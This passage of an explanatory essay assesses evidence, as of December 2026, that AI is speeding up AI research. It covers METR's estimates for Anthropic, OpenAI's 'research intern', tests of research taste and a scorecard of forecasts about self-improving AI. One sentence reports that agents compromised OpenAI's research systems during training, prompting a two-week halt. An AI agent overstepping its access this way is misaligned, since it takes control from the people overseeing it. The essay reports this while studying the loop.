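| Share of code that AI writes | More than 80% at Anthropic | Counts lines, whatever they are worth |
| Speed of a task | 4–18% less time in METR's second trial | Programmers held back the tasks where AI helps most |
| Speed of research | 2.3 times the best experts' efficiency in TasteVal | Small, tidy problems that somebody else chose |
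| Speed of capability growth | About twice the earlier pace at Anthropic | An outside estimate with a wide range |

Companies can count the first quantity directly. METR has measured the second in an experiment, but outside the leading laboratories and with AI that is now old. Nobody has run a similar experiment on a whole laboratory's research.

The last figure comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October 2026. According to Globaia, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up by October, and it ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause.

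If that guess is right, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 or 1.8 times as fast. This is close to the 1.6 calculated from the staff's estimates, but both numbers are too uncertain for the agreement to mean much. The effect is much larger than AlphaEvolve's 1% and much smaller than the eightfold increase in code.

### How near the loop is to closing

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, taken the measurements and published the result itself.

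The definition is also easier to meet than the word "intern" suggests. People had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and decide whether to continue. In July, they halted reinforcement learning on their newest models for two weeks after agents compromised the company's research systems.

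Anthropic says that AI can't yet build its successor unaided and may never do so, but that this could happen "sooner than most institutions are prepared for". It says the remaining gap is in judging which problems matter and which results to trust. METR also judged that the speed-up came mainly from AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though some researchers saw "signs of life".

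The evidence on judgement is mixed. Anthropic took 129 moments at which one of its researchers had gone down an unproductive path and asked models what they would have done instead. Its best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But because the test included only bad choices, they were easier to beat than a researcher's usual choices.

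AI has done worse at judging whole projects. In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic tested models on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The models picked the proposal that experienced researchers preferred about 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and another human researcher would get an estimated 77%. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 proposals based on the literature up to 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models chose broad directions similar to the researchers' but fell far behind on concrete approaches. However, that comparison measures agreement with people, so a model with better ideas than everyone else would also do badly on it.

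Anthropic argues the gap may matter less than it seems. Most progress in AI comes from trying something, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and AI is now good at that. If people only had to choose directions, each could steer far more work than before. This is plausible for the kind of progress AI companies have made recently, but it means the speed-up depends on how many good directions people can supply.

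Jaffe and Sherburn used one forecasting model to calculate what would follow if their trend continued. The chance that better research taste alone would make progress accelerate without limit rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superhuman AI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these results naive extrapolations. The calculation assumes that AI improves as quickly at choosing problems as at designing experiments, and the other two tests give reason to doubt this.

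They also applied their result to Cunningham and colleagues' condition for a self-sustaining loop. If AI directed every experiment and no money went to human researchers, the loop would meet the condition for most plausible values. If people still received a third of the money, it would fail whenever experiments took more than about 30% of spending. The rough estimates for OpenAI were about a third for people and about 60% for experiments. On these numbers, the loop could not yet sustain itself, though it might once companies had replaced most of their researchers.

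Critics also complain that companies say too little about how close they are to automating research. In February 2026, Anthropic judged the risk from automated research to be very low because its model Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace entry-level researchers. That claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In an earlier review, METR (2026) noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's more basic objection was that AI could greatly speed up research before it replaced anybody.

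In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that faster AI progress was creating new dangers and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). His warning is some evidence that the acceleration is real, because he has access to OpenAI's unreleased models and a company gains less from asking for restrictions than from boasting about its tools.

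### Scoring the predictions

| Prediction | Whose side | End of 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loop begins with one program that redesigns itself | Yudkowsky in 1998 | Failed | Failed |
| AI takes over research task by task, with people directing it | Drexler | Held | Held |
| A separate specialised system does each task | Drexler | Failed | Failed |
| AI speeds up research noticeably while people still do much of it | Christiano | Not yet tested | Held |
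| A whole civilisation, not a single mind, builds better AI | Chollet | Held | Held |
| Better AI will not qualitatively change the pace | Chollet | Too vague to score | Too vague to score |
| No AI can design an AI greater than itself | Chollet | Not yet tested | Not yet tested |
| An AI better than people at AI research soon leaves them far behind | Good, Yudkowsky | Not yet tested | Not yet tested |

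The first prediction fails because AI was already improving AI in 2025 as part of a company's ordinary engineering. Yudkowsky had mostly given up the idea of a seed AI by 2017, so the failure counts against that idea more than against his later view. A system good enough to take over the whole process could still appear, and it would look rather like what he described in 1998.

Drexler came closest to predicting how AI would take on the work of AI research, but he wrongly expected a different system for each job. Companies mostly use the same general model to write code, find faults and monitor training runs. This makes the last step easier than he supposed, because if one model can already do most of the separate tasks, a company may need only to give it a longer assignment.

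The verdict on Christiano's prediction changes in 2026. At the end of 2025, the best evidence was a saving of 1% and a trial in which AI slowed people down, and METR thinks other causes played a large part in that year's late acceleration. The verdict for December 2026 relies on METR's estimate that the pace doubled. If the pace had risen only 1.3 times, with AI responsible for 80% of the increase, AI would have made research only about 24% faster, and calling that "noticeably" faster would be generous.

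Chollet was right that thousands of people, with all their tools and written knowledge, were building AI in 2026. But AI had become one of those tools, and METR estimated that it had helped to double the pace within about a year. He could call AI one more technology that speeds up civilisation's work, as computers did. But he didn't expect that a tool might take over so many of its users' jobs.
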